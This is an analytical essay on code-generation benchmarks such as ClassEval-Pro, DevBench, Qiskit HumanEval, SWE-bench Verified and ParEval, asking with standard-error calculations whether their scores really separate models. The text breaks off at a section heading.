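In *ClassEval-Pro*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) test models on writing whole classes, which are bundles of functions that share data. The classes average about 113 lines, compared with 11.5 for a HumanEval solution. To build the tasks, the researchers collected Python classes from GitHub repositories created since January 2025 and merged them into new ones, for instance combining a database query builder with a computer-game inventory. A language model wrote the tests and the reference solutions. The researchers kept the 300 tasks whose reference solution passed every test and whose tests ran at least 90% of its lines.

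The best of five models solves 45.6% of the tasks and the worst 27.9%. The paper treats this 17.7-point gap as confirmation that the benchmark separates models. The table shows each model's score when it writes the class in one pass, the share of methods it gets right in those attempts, and its scores under two other ways of generating the class.

| Model | Whole class, one pass (%) | Individual methods, one pass (%) | Whole class, bottom-up (%) | Whole class, compositional (%) |
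|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-480B | 45.6 | 84.2 | 46.3 | 13.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 45.1 | 83.0 | 31.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.7 | 80.5 | 45.5 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 40.5 | 78.2 | 38.6 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27.9 | 61.3 | 37.3 | 17.7 |

With 300 tasks, an unpaired test on single attempts can separate two models that score around 45% only if their scores differ by at least about eight points. The first three models are within 0.9 points of one another, and the first four are within 5.1. Nearly all the separation in the one-pass column comes from GPT-5.1, which is 3.3 standard errors below the model above it.

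The models' ranking, including GPT-5.1's last place, depends on how they are asked to write a class. Bottom-up generation, in which the model first writes the methods that others depend on, raises GPT-5.1's score to 37.3% and lowers Kimi K2's to 31.5%, which puts Kimi K2 last. In compositional generation, the model writes each method without seeing the others, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score falls to 1.3%.

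Comparing the two one-pass columns isolates the effect of length. A class counts as solved only if all its methods work together, which lowers Qwen3-480B's score from 84.2% on methods to 45.6% on classes. Yet the longer task does not separate these models any better. The first three are 3.7 points apart on methods and 0.9 on classes, and even GPT-5.1's distance from the leader shrinks from 22.9 points to 17.7.

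### DevBench and the tie at 43%

DevBench has a large sample, which most of these benchmarks lack. Kumarappan and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, studied records of more than a billion code completions to find situations in which programmers often rejected or rewrote a model's suggestion. Three language models then wrote artificial tasks of the same kinds, and human reviewers checked them. The final set has 1,800 tasks, 50 for each combination of six programming languages and six categories, and each tested model attempts every task five times.

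OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores highest at 43.5%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 43.3% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 40.5%. Qwen3.6-27B scores lowest of the nine models, at 18.0%. The 25.5-point gap between first and last is about 17 standard errors, far beyond chance, but the 0.2-point gap between the first two is only 0.1 standard errors. GPT-5.5's three-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 falls just short of the unpaired threshold, which is 3.2 points at the top of the list. A paired test would probably detect this lead, since the paired threshold would be about 2.3 points by Wang's rule of thumb.

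In Akhtar and colleagues' terms, then, the benchmark is stagnant for the first two models, which tie far below the ceiling.

The benchmark separates GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek within categories, but averaging each model's scores across categories hides the difference. GPT-5.5 scores 51.4% on completing complicated syntax, compared with 32.4% for DeepSeek. On tasks that require working out what the surrounding code is for, DeepSeek leads by 55.5% to 37.6%. With 300 tasks per category, both gaps are more than four standard errors wide, so they remain significant after correcting for comparisons in six categories.

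Claude Opus 4.7 places third despite scoring only 9.9% in C#, which is a sixth of the benchmark, so its average over the other five languages must be 46.6%. Kumarappan and colleagues interpret this as a real weakness in C#. Mistral Medium 3.5's C# result is harder to explain that way. Its output has a textual similarity of 0.00 to the reference solutions, although the model has the highest similarity of all in Python and Java. Even poor C# would share a few words with good C#, so it is more likely that the model returned nothing usable or that the test harness failed to extract its code.

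### Quantum code and the missing import

Programs for quantum computers are a specialist subject with less public code to learn from. Qiskit is IBM's Python library for writing them, and Qiskit HumanEval adapts HumanEval's format to it in 151 tasks. It comes in a standard and a hard version. Seefried and colleagues, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, ran 15 models on both, with five attempts per task, as part of an audit of quantum-code benchmarks. These are some of their results:

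| Model | Standard, pass@1 (%) | Standard, pass@5 (%) | Hard, pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.7 | 98.7 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.6 | 98.0 | 58.1 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 95.1 | 98.7 | 28.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.7 | 72.2 | 44.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.7 | 70.9 | 56.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 65.2 | 69.5 | 0.1 |

Muse-Glimmer, an open Meta model with 30 billion parameters, scores 24 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the standard version but 28 points lower on the hard one. Gemma, a small Google model, solves two-thirds of the tasks on the standard version and almost none on the hard one.

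Part of the explanation is that the hard version changes the prompt. In the standard version, the model completes a Python function after being given its beginning and a line that imports Qiskit. The hard version describes the task in words and leaves the model to write all the code. Seefried and colleagues print one pair of prompts, for a function that creates an empty quantum circuit, in which the task and the test are identical. One failed answer to a hard prompt was valid code for Cirq, a different quantum library, because the prompt hadn't supplied the Qiskit import. Seefried and colleagues attribute the differences between the versions to prompt format as well as difficulty. A large drop from the standard version to the hard one may mean that a model can't do quantum programming without help, or only that it handles the hard version's format badly.

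The audit does not explain Claude Fable 5.1's score of 70.7%. Allowing four more attempts (pass@5) barely raises it, so the model fails mostly the same tasks each time. Seven other models, including Gemma and two that IBM specialised for Qiskit, also score between 69.5% and 72.2% at pass@5, and no model scores between 72.2% and 98.0%. It seems unlikely that eight such different models would all reach the limit of their skill at nearly the same score.

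Scores also cluster on QuanBench-117, another benchmark in the audit, where eight models score either 84.6% or 85.5% at pass@5. Every model failed the same 17 of its 117 tasks, and Seefried and colleagues traced the main failure on all 17 to imports in the benchmark's own reference or test code. A model that fails those tasks can score at most 85.5%. The 70% barrier on Qiskit HumanEval may have a similar technical cause, though it doesn't block every model, since three got past it. The 24-point gap between Muse-Glimmer and Claude Fable 5.1 is highly significant statistically, but until someone finds the cause of the barrier, it is weak evidence of which model is better at quantum programming.

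GPT-5's score of 46.5% on the standard version is flawed because the model returned no code in 42% of its attempts. Nearly all of those attempts stopped at exactly 2,048 tokens, which suggests that the model reached its token limit before it wrote an answer. Of the attempts that contained code, 80% passed.

The hard version widened the gap at the top. GPT-6 Astra leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 1.1 points on the standard version (p = 0.13) and by 5.7 on the hard one (p = 0.016). After Holm's correction for all 105 pairs of models, the second p-value rises to 0.23. This correction is severe if a reader planned to compare only these two models, but fair if the reader is checking whether a leaderboard's winner is really ahead. None of the audit's five main benchmarks separates its top two models after correction. However, 340 of the 471 comparisons between pairs of models are significant, so the benchmarks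 still separate most pairs.

Seefried and colleagues also wrote a 96-task benchmark and found mistakes in it. On one group of tasks, the checks required a value in a form that the prompts did not specify. GPT-6 Astra scored 1.2%, the lowest of the five leading models. When the team removed that requirement and rescored the same programs, the model's score rose to 92.9%, the highest of the five.

### Seventeen engineering problems

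Engineers use finite element analysis to calculate how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into many small pieces and solving equations for all of them together. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) asked 15 models to write such calculations as Python functions without running the code first. The scores look well spread, from 54.1% (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 87.1% (Claude Fable 5.1) for the nine proprietary models and from 32.9% to 62.4% for the six open ones.

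These percentages rest on 17 tasks with five attempts at each. Hamdi and colleagues report no error bars, but they publish the number of successful attempts on every task, so the errors can be calculated. Claude Fable 5.1's score has a standard error of 6.8 points when calculated from the 17 task averages. With so few tasks, that gives a 95% interval of roughly 14 points either way. Treating all 85 attempts as independent would give a standard error of only 3.6 points, but attempts at the same task tend to have the same result: the model solves 13 tasks every time and one never.

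Pairing the models by task gives the following gaps:

- Claude Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra, one of two models in second place, by 4.7 points with a standard error of 6.5, so the two are indistinguishable.
- It leads GPT-5.6 Luna by 32.9 points with a standard error of 8.9, which is a clear difference.

The 17 tasks also include only 11 distinct problems, because several tasks repeat a problem with more or less of the code supplied. Some tasks hardly affect the gaps between models. Fourteen of the 15 models solve one mesh-building task on all five attempts, while 71 of the 75 attempts at another task, on the shape functions of a triangular element, fail.

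Hamdi and colleagues also report a stricter measure, the chance that three attempts at a task all succeed. On this measure, Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra grows from 4.7 points to 10.6. The standard error also grows, from 6.5 to 10.1, so the lead is still only about one standard error.

A second experiment, which asked these two models to write tests that accept a correct program and reject faulty ones, separated them better than a stricter question did. GPT-6 Astra succeeded with 82.6% of its tests and Claude Fable 5.1 with 49.9%. This gap is 2.9 standard errors if the 17 tasks count as independent and a little over two if variants of one problem are grouped. This is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that the models differ in how well they check code, even though their scores for writing it are too close to separate them.

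Giving the models tools, by contrast, brought their scores closer together. Six of them repeated the programming tasks as agents that could run and correct their code in the team's own simple scaffold. The gap between best and worst narrowed from 45.9 points to 28.3. DeepSeek V4 Flash, last of the six without tools, doubled its score to 65.9% and rose to fourth.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

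SWE-bench is much closer to a programmer's daily work than any benchmark of single functions. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects, and the model must change a project's code so that a set of hidden tests passes. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the problems and published 500 they judged sound under the name SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure for new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

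Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six people reviewing each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. The most common flaw, found in 35.5%, was that the tests required details of the original programmer's solution. For example, one problem is to make a diagram tool recognise Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which is not named in the description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

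The audited problems were the difficult ones, so the rate for the whole benchmark may be lower. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If no honest solution could pass any of them, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. At these scores, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about five points to separate two models, so a new model could be much better than the record holder at repairing software without scoring measurably higher.

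GPT-5.2 still solved 31 of the problems that should be almost impossible, and OpenAI's second reason explains how. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the benchmark's problems. All three reproduced details of the problems or the original fixes that they could hardly have guessed. Given only a problem's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the problem's description and the exact code change.

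The two faults make each other worse. When a test requires a name that appears only in the original fix, a model that has memorized the fix passes, but a model that works out a correct solution itself fails.

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind. When OpenAI asked models the same questions about SWE-bench Pro, it found some contamination too, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model could recite a complete fix.

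## ParEval: 420 tasks in parallel and scientific code

ParEval, like HumanEval, tests models on one function at a time, but most of its functions must run in parallel. Nichols and colleagues at the University of Maryland released it in 2024 with scientific programmers in mind. A correct program is of little use to them if it runs slowly. Most code benchmarks at the time consisted of short Python exercises, and none that the team reviewed tested parallel code or measured how fast a program ran.

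### Sixty problems, seven versions each

ParEval has five problems in each of 12 types. Some are familiar exercises, such as sorting a list, searching it, or counting how many values fall into each range (a histogram). Reductions combine a list into one value, such as a sum, and transforms apply the same function to every element. Scans include prefix sums and running minimums. The other six types come from scientific computing: dense and sparse linear algebra (a sparse matrix is mostly zeros), Fourier transforms, geometry, graphs, and stencils, which update each cell of a grid from its neighbours.

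Each problem comes in seven versions, one per execution model: serial code, OpenMP, MPI, CUDA, Kokkos, HIP (AMD's counterpart to CUDA), and a combination of MPI and OpenMP in which each process runs several threads. That makes 60 serial tasks and 360 parallel ones, all in C++ or its CUDA and HIP dialects.

For example, the prompt for the Kokkos version of the running-minimum problem opens with `#include <Kokkos_Core.hpp>`, which loads the library. A comment then gives the instructions, which are to replace each number in an array with the smallest value so far and to "Use Kokkos to compute in parallel". Two worked examples follow. In one, [8, 6, −1, 7, 3, 4, 4] becomes [8, 6, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1]. The prompt ends with the first line of the function, `void partialMinimums(Kokkos::View<float*> &x) {`, and the model writes the rest. Nichols and colleagues included the `#include` line because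 they found that models were more likely to use the right library correctly with it.

The team altered the standard textbook problems to make memorised answers less useful. One scan task, for example, is a reverse prefix sum rather than the usual one. A programmer who understands prefix sums can easily handle the change, but a model that has only memorised the usual code will get it wrong. This protection has weakened, as HumanEval's did, because the prompts and test code are now public on GitHub. Even in 2024, the team could not check what GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Phind-V2 (an open model that a company had trained further on undisclosed code) had been trained on.

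### What counts as correct

A program must meet four conditions to pass:

- It compiles.
- It finishes within three minutes. The team chose inputs on which any reasonable solution takes much less.
- Its results match those of a sequential baseline, a fast solution that the team wrote by hand.
- It uses the execution model that the prompt named.

An example in Nichols and colleagues' conference slides shows why the last condition matters. The prompt asks for a dot product in OpenMP, multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products. One sample answer puts an OpenMP instruction above an ordinary loop, so all the threads add to the same total at once, a race condition that will often make the result wrong. It lacks the clause `reduction(+:sum)`, which gives each thread its own subtotal and adds the subtotals at the end. The other answer is the same loop without OpenMP. It computes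 the right total and would pass a HumanEval-style test, but it fails ParEval because it doesn't run in parallel.

The harness enforces this rule by searching the program's text for certain strings. This catches a program with no OpenMP in it, but could miss one that uses OpenMP for a trivial loop and does the main computation sequentially. Timing the program would reveal the problem.

### Measuring speed

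Nichols and colleagues therefore introduced two measures of speed. A program's speedup is the baseline's running time divided by its own, so a program that takes a quarter of the time has a speedup of 4. Speedup@k is the expected best speedup among k generated programs. For one prompt with N samples, sorted from slowest to fastest, it is

speedupₙ@k = Σⱼ [ C(j−1, k−1) / C(N, k) ] × T* / Tⱼ,ₙ

where T* is the baseline's time and Tⱼ,ₙ is the time of sample j on n threads or processes. The part in square brackets is the probability that sample j is the fastest in a random group of k, since the other k−1 members must all come from the j−1 slower samples. The benchmark's score is the average over all prompts.

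Suppose a model writes three programs with speedups of 1, 2 and 8. The best speedups in the three possible pairs are 2, 8 and 8, so speedup@2 is their average, 18/3 = 6. The formula gives the same answer because the best speedup in a random pair is 2 with probability 1/3 and 8 with probability 2/3, and 2/3 + 16/3 = 6. Speedup@1 is the average of all three speedups, about 3.7.

Efficiency@k divides each speedup by n, the number of threads or processes. If the programs in the example ran on 32 threads, efficiency@2 would be 6/32, or 0.19. A value of 1 means that 32 threads finish the job 32 times as fast as the baseline.

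These measures can separate models that pass@1 cannot. If two models solve the same tasks, but one's programs run at the baseline's speed and the other's run eight times faster, the models have the same pass@1 score but very different speedups. A speed measure could therefore stay useful after every model passes every test.

The speedup formula needs a running time for every sample, but the definition gives no rule for a program that fails. If failures count as a speedup of zero, the score mixes speed with correctness. If failures are excluded, each model's score covers a different set of tasks, and a model that solves only the easy ones may look fast. ParEval also describes a variant, speedupₘₐₓ@k, as the maximum over all thread counts, but at k = 1 the published formula gives the average.

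A single very large speedup can also distort an average. If 59 prompts have a speedup of 1 and one has a speedup of 1,000, the average is almost 18, although nearly every program is no faster than the baseline. Nichols and colleagues encountered this with search problems, whose speedups were larger than the number of threads, and left them out of the speed results. A parallel search can be that fast when one thread happens to start right beside the target.

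The speedup measured for the same code also depends on the machine. The ParEval team timed OpenMP and Kokkos programs on up to 32 threads, MPI programs on up to 512 processes, and CUDA programs on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. The team warns that timings must come from the same hardware to be compared fairly.

More recently, *CodegenBench* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed how large these effects can be by testing nine models on 106 standard linear algebra routines. Of the correct programs that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote, 52% beat the baseline on an Intel processor, but only 32% did on a Kunpeng processor, which has a different design. The baseline made an even bigger difference. On another set of 20 tasks, 83% of the model's correct programs beat the baseline on the same Kunpeng chip. Li and colleagues explain that the linear algebra baselines are libraries that experts have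 tuned by hand, while the 20 tasks have plain, unoptimised baselines. A speedup therefore depends as much on the baseline as on the model.

### The 2024 results

Nichols and colleagues tested seven models, calculating pass@1 from 20 attempts per task. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both solved about 76% of the serial tasks. On the parallel tasks, GPT-3.5 scored 39.6% and GPT-4 scored 37.8%. The five open models scored lower, from 10.2% for Meta's CodeLlama-34B to 32% for Phind-V2. When allowed 20 tries per task, Phind-V2 solved 46% of the parallel tasks, but the gains from additional tries were shrinking for all the open models. The team did not run this test on the GPT models because of the cost.

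Scores fell as the execution model differed more from serial code. OpenMP was the easiest of the parallel systems, since a correct answer may be the serial loop with one extra line. GPT-4 solved 60% of the OpenMP tasks. For the larger models, Kokkos came next, followed by CUDA and HIP. MPI, alone or combined with OpenMP, was generally the hardest because the programmer has to decide which process holds which data and when to send it.

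*HPC-Coder-V2* (Chaturvedi, Nichols et al., 2024) attributes the gap between models' performance on serial and parallel code to the small amount of parallel code in training data and the intrinsic difficulty of the task. The Kokkos results suggest that both matter. Small models did badly on Kokkos, which fits a shortage of examples, since it is a niche library. But larger models did better on Kokkos than on MPI, which is more widely used, so a shortage of examples can't be the only cause.

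Nearly all the models did best on transform problems, in which each element can be processed independently, and they also did well on reductions and searches. Sparse linear algebra was generally the worst type, and scans, Fourier transforms, geometry and sorting were also near the bottom for most models. The team had not expected the models to struggle with sorts and scans, which have well-known parallel solutions. OpenMP and MPI also have built-in scan operations.

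These breakdowns are less certain than they look, because each problem type has only five problems. The seven language models agree fairly well about which types are hard, but they all answered the same five problems per type, so we can't tell from their agreement whether scans in general are hard for language models or only these five. Splitting the results by both execution model and problem type leaves five prompts per combination. GPT-4 was the best model on search and the best on Kokkos, yet it did poorly on Kokkos searches, which may be chance with so few prompts.

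In a second experiment, the models translated a correct program from one execution model into another. This helped the smaller models a lot. CodeLlama-7B wrote correct OpenMP code 20% of the time from a description and 52% of the time from a correct serial program. Evidently, much of its difficulty with OpenMP was in solving the underlying problem, which the serial program had already done. All the models did better at MPI when they started from serial code, but GPT-3.5 did no better at OpenMP, and neither GPT model did better at Kokkos when it started from CUDA code. Translation improved correctness much more than speed. The main exception was MPI, where GPT-4 and two CodeLlama models produced considerably faster programs when translating than when writing from scratch.

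Nichols and colleagues also report that the models that were most often correct did not necessarily write the fastest code. GPT-3.5 had the highest parallel pass@1, but GPT-4 had the highest average speedup, 20.3 times the baseline. This is weak evidence, since the two models' pass@1 scores are only 1.8 points apart and either could be the more accurate. Phind-V2 is a better example, because it trailed both GPT models on correctness but its MPI programs used their processes most efficiently. Its OpenMP programs were the least efficient. None of the models used parallel hardware well, and even GPT-4, which had the highest average efficiency of the seven, reached only 0.13.

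### Eleven models on two benchmarks

The University of Maryland's *ParEval Leaderboard* (2024) lists 11 models with their scores on HumanEval and on ParEval's serial and parallel tasks. Here they are in order of their HumanEval scores:

| Model | HumanEval, pass@1 (%) | ParEval parallel, pass@1 (%) | ParEval serial, pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.1 | 37.8 | 76.1 |
| Phind-V2 | 71.9 | 32.1 | 65.6 |
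| Gemini Pro | 67.7 | 25.1 | 59.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.5 | 39.6 | 76.0 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 46.3 | 23.1 | 61.6 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 45.1 | 10.2 | 54.0 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 35.4 | 15.9 | 59.4 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 35.0 | 17.4 | 52.8 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 31.7 | 9.6 | 42.7 |
| StarCoderBase | 30.3 | 18.6 | 51.7 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 29.9 | 15.3 | 48.4 |

The rank correlation between the HumanEval and parallel columns is about 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The 95% interval is wide, roughly 0.3 to 0.9, because there are so few models.

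Nearly all of that agreement comes from the split between strong and weak models. The same four models lead both columns, StarCoder2-15B is fifth in both, and the same six are at the bottom. The rank correlation is −0.2 within both the top four and the bottom six. Groups this small can't establish a negative relation, but there is no sign that a model's HumanEval rank within its group predicts its rank on parallel code.

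That could mean that parallel programming is a separate ability, or that models within a group are too close together for either benchmark to rank them.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The rankings differ most strikingly at the top, where GPT-4 leads GPT-3.5 by 22.6 points on HumanEval but trails it by 1.8 on ParEval's parallel tasks. Nichols and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may be better suited to parallel code. But the two models tie on ParEval's serial tasks, so whatever removed GPT-4's lead can't be specific to parallel programming.

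Part of the answer is that the HumanEval scores belong to older versions of the models. ParEval tested OpenAI's November 2023 versions but took its HumanEval scores from the *Zero-Shot Replication Framework*, a project that reruns published evaluations. Those scores, 61.5% for GPT-3.5 and 84.1% for GPT-4, are for the June versions. For the November versions, EvalPlus lists 76.8% for GPT-3.5 and 85.4% for GPT-4. *Magicoder* (2023), a paper on a family of open code models, reports 72.6% and 85.4%. The gap on HumanEval is therefore between 9 and 13 points. With either score, GPT-3.5 moves up to second place on HumanEval, and the rank correlation across the 11 models rises from 0.75 to 0.80.

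Noise could account for much of the remaining difference. On ParEval's 60 serial tasks, the gap between these two models has a standard error of about 8 points, by the one-attempt formula without pairing, so a real nine-point lead could easily fail to show up. The parallel tasks are harder to judge because the 360 prompts come from only 60 problems. The standard error of the gap would be 3.6 points if all the prompts were independent, and 8.9 if the six parallel versions of each problem always passed or failed together. GPT-3.5's 1.8-point lead is well under one standard error either way. Whether the parallel result contradicts a nine-point lead for GPT-4 depends on how correlated the versions are. The results differ by 3 standard errors if the prompts are independent, but by only 1.2 if the versions always pass or fail together.

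Miller's clustered standard error could settle this if the analyst had every model's result on every prompt, but the leaderboard does not include those results. Even with them, 60 problems is a small sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem, for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. It also reports that they can fail when questions are clustered.

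### Do repeated answers explain it?

CodeLlama-34B beats the two smaller CodeLlama models on HumanEval and on ParEval's serial tasks, yet it scores 10.2% on the parallel tasks, compared with 17.4% for the 13-billion-parameter version and 15.3% for the smallest. Nichols and colleagues found that both CodeLlama-34B and GPT-4 often gave the same answer in most or all of their 20 attempts. They suggest that larger models are more "confident", which lowers pass@1 when the repeated answer is wrong.

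Repeating the same answer can raise a score as well as lower it, because a model that repeats a right answer passes 20 times out of 20. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If it always gives its likelier answer, its average score stays the same, but the variance between questions triples. On hard tasks, repetition may well lower the score, because a model may never solve a task that it would otherwise have solved three times in ten. That might explain why the larger CodeLlama model fell behind on parallel tasks but not on serial ones.

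For the open models, the team also drew 200 samples per task at a temperature of 0.8 instead of 0.2, which makes answers more varied. If repetition had been holding CodeLlama-34B back, it should have caught up when it had 20 varied attempts at each task, but the order of the models stayed the same. This is only partial evidence against the explanation, because a very confident model may still repeat itself at the higher temperature.

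Repetition certainly makes the scores noisier. Twenty identical answers provide no more information than one, so the one-attempt formula is close to right for these two models. By that formula, CodeLlama-34B is 2.8 standard errors behind the 13-billion-parameter version if all 360 prompts are independent, and 1.1 behind if only the 60 problems are. Its low score may reflect a real weakness, but the published totals aren't enough to confirm it.

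### A better-controlled comparison

The leaderboard compares models from different companies, and its HumanEval scores come from different harnesses. Chaturvedi, Nichols and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner comparison in *Creating Code LLMs for HPC*. They trained DeepSeek-Coder, an open model, on about 120,000 artificial examples of scientific and parallel code. Some runs started from the base model and others from the instruct version, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions.

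The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored higher on ParEval's parallel tasks when training started from the base version rather than the instruct version (20.8% vs. 16.5%), but lower on HumanEval (48.6% vs. 63.1%). The same pattern held in all four such comparisons, across two model sizes and two training methods, although the gap on parallel tasks was only one or two points for the larger model.

The 14.5-point difference on HumanEval is 2.7 standard errors and probably real, but the 4.3-point difference on the parallel tasks is at most 1.5 standard errors. The two versions score almost the same on the serial tasks (54.0% and 54.8%), so the instruct version's large advantage on HumanEval shows up in neither part of ParEval. Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's instruction data may have contained HumanEval's prompts. Another possible explanation is that the data contained a lot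 of Python, which would help on HumanEval but do little for C++. Either would explain an unusually high HumanEval score, so the result is better evidence that HumanEval overstates some models' coding ability than that parallel coding is a separate skill.

### Which benchmark separated these models better?

ParEval's parallel tasks were much harder than HumanEval for every model on the leaderboard, but they did not separate the models better. HumanEval scores span 54 points, or about 12 standard errors. The parallel scores span 30 points, which is 10 standard errors if the prompts are independent and 4 if only the problems are independent. The November version of GPT-4 also leads GPT-3.5 by 2.0 to 2.9 standard errors on HumanEval, while their scores on the parallel tasks are too close to distinguish.

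These results are weak evidence about current models, because the leaderboard was last updated on March 5, 2024. The University of Maryland's *Parallel Code Foundry* page, which lists a paper from September 2025, still describes it as up to date. In 2024, GPT-4 was well below the maximum score on HumanEval, but the top models are now close to it. ParEval's advantage would be the room it leaves for scores above 40%, but only results from newer models can show whether their scores spread out in that range.

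## The same eight models on HumanEval and ParEval

The ParEval leaderboard takes its HumanEval scores from other projects' harnesses, so it is a poor test of which benchmark separates models better. In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) ran eight open models on both benchmarks themselves. The models, four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder family and four from Meta's Llama 3 family, range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The team used ParEval's 60 serial and 60 OpenMP tasks.

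Zi and colleagues conclude that ParEval's tasks are "stronger discriminators of model capability" than HumanEval's. Their argument rests mainly on an experiment with altered prompts, but they also publish each model's pass@1 with the original prompts:

| Model | HumanEval, 164 tasks (%) | ParEval serial, 60 tasks (%) | ParEval OpenMP, 60 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 65.9 | 51.7 | 30.0 |
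| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 76.2 | 71.7 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 77.4 | 81.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 86.6 | 80.0 | 66.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.5 | 28.3 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.6 | 46.7 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.2 | 58.3 | 36.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.4 | 75.0 | 53.3 |

All eight models score much lower on OpenMP than on HumanEval. The score gap between the smallest and largest Qwen models grows from 20.7 points on HumanEval to 36.7 on OpenMP, while the gap for the Llama models is about the same on both (43.9 and 43.3 points).

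The smallest Llama model is probably the reason. It solves only 6 of the 60 OpenMP tasks, so it has little room to fall further behind. It trails the 3-billion-parameter Llama by 20 points on HumanEval but by only 8 on OpenMP. A harder benchmark leaves strong models more room to improve, but weak models can then all get similarly low scores.

### Wider gaps, fewer tasks

The Qwen gap on OpenMP is wider, but it also rests on 60 tasks instead of 164, which makes it noisier. Dividing each gap by its unpaired standard error puts the two benchmarks on the same footing. For the smallest and largest Qwen models on HumanEval, the standard error of the gap is

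√( 0.659 × 0.341 / 164 + 0.866 × 0.134 / 164 ) = 0.046

and 0.207 / 0.046 is about 4.5. On the OpenMP tasks it is

√( 0.300 × 0.700 / 60 + 0.667 × 0.333 / 60 ) = 0.085

and 0.367 / 0.085 is about 4.3. The gap is 1.8 times as wide on OpenMP, but the noise is 1.9 times as large, so the harder suite gains nothing.

The same calculation for other pairs gives these results, with each gap in points and the number of standard errors in brackets:

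| Pair | HumanEval | ParEval serial | ParEval OpenMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B and 14B | 20.7 (4.5) | 28.3 (3.4) | 36.7 (4.3) |
| Qwen 7B and 14B | 9.2 (2.2) | −1.7 (−0.2) | 15.0 (1.7) |
| Llama 1B and 70B | 43.9 (8.9) | 46.7 (5.8) | 43.3 (5.8) |
| Llama 8B and 70B | 12.2 (2.4) | 16.7 (2.0) | 16.7 (1.9) |

HumanEval has the highest ratio in every row. Its ratio is negligibly higher than OpenMP's for the first pair and much higher for the third. For the two closer pairs, HumanEval's ratio exceeds the usual significance threshold of 1.96, while OpenMP's falls just short.

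HumanEval separates 23 of the 28 pairs of models at the 5% level, while the serial tasks separate 18 and the OpenMP tasks 16, all without correction for multiple comparisons. OpenMP separates only one pair that HumanEval does not, the smallest Qwen model and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. They are 8.5 points apart on HumanEval and 23.3 on OpenMP, perhaps because the Llama model is a generalist whose size helps more on unfamiliar code. With 28 pairs compared, this result could also be due to chance.

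ParEval therefore doesn't tell these eight models apart better than HumanEval does, even though its scores have wider gaps. The calculation uses only the published totals, so results for individual tasks could change this conclusion.

### How many parallel tasks would be enough?

Task for task, ParEval does better than these totals suggest. The number of standard errors in a gap grows with the square root of the number of tasks. To match HumanEval on the two larger Qwen models, a suite of OpenMP tasks would therefore need

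60 × (2.17 / 1.69)² ≈ 100 tasks

if both models kept their present scores. So 100 tasks of this kind would do the work of HumanEval's 164. For the smallest and largest Qwen models the figure is only 66. For the smallest and largest Llama models it is 142, because the gap there is no wider on OpenMP than on HumanEval.

Matching HumanEval is a weak standard, though, because HumanEval itself can't reliably separate the two larger Qwen models. If the true gap between them were exactly the one observed, the difference would be statistically significant in about 58% of trials with a new set of 164 HumanEval-style tasks, and in about 39% with a new set of 60 OpenMP tasks. Detecting the gap in 80% of trials would take about 270 HumanEval-style tasks or 165 OpenMP tasks.

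The additional tasks must also be new problems, because ParEval's other parallel prompts are further versions of the same 60.

Evidence from other benchmarks also suggests that the number of tasks matters more than their difficulty for telling models apart. *Eval-Arena*, a project that Wang and eleven colleagues released in 2024, compares thousands of pairs of models on existing benchmarks. One of its measures divides the gap between two models from the same family by the noise in that gap, then adjusts the result to a doubling in model size. The median is 1.12 for HumanEval but only 0.50 for HumanEval+, despite its stricter tests. MBPP, with 378 easy problems, reaches 1.98. According to the project's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *Eval Arena* page, the number of tasks affects this ratio most, and MBPP has a higher ratio than HumanEval even though its problems seem to be of lower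 quality.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to ParEval, because HumanEval+ changes only the tests while ParEval changes the problems. But it is a second case where a harder benchmark of modest size was no better at ranking models.

### What pairing could change

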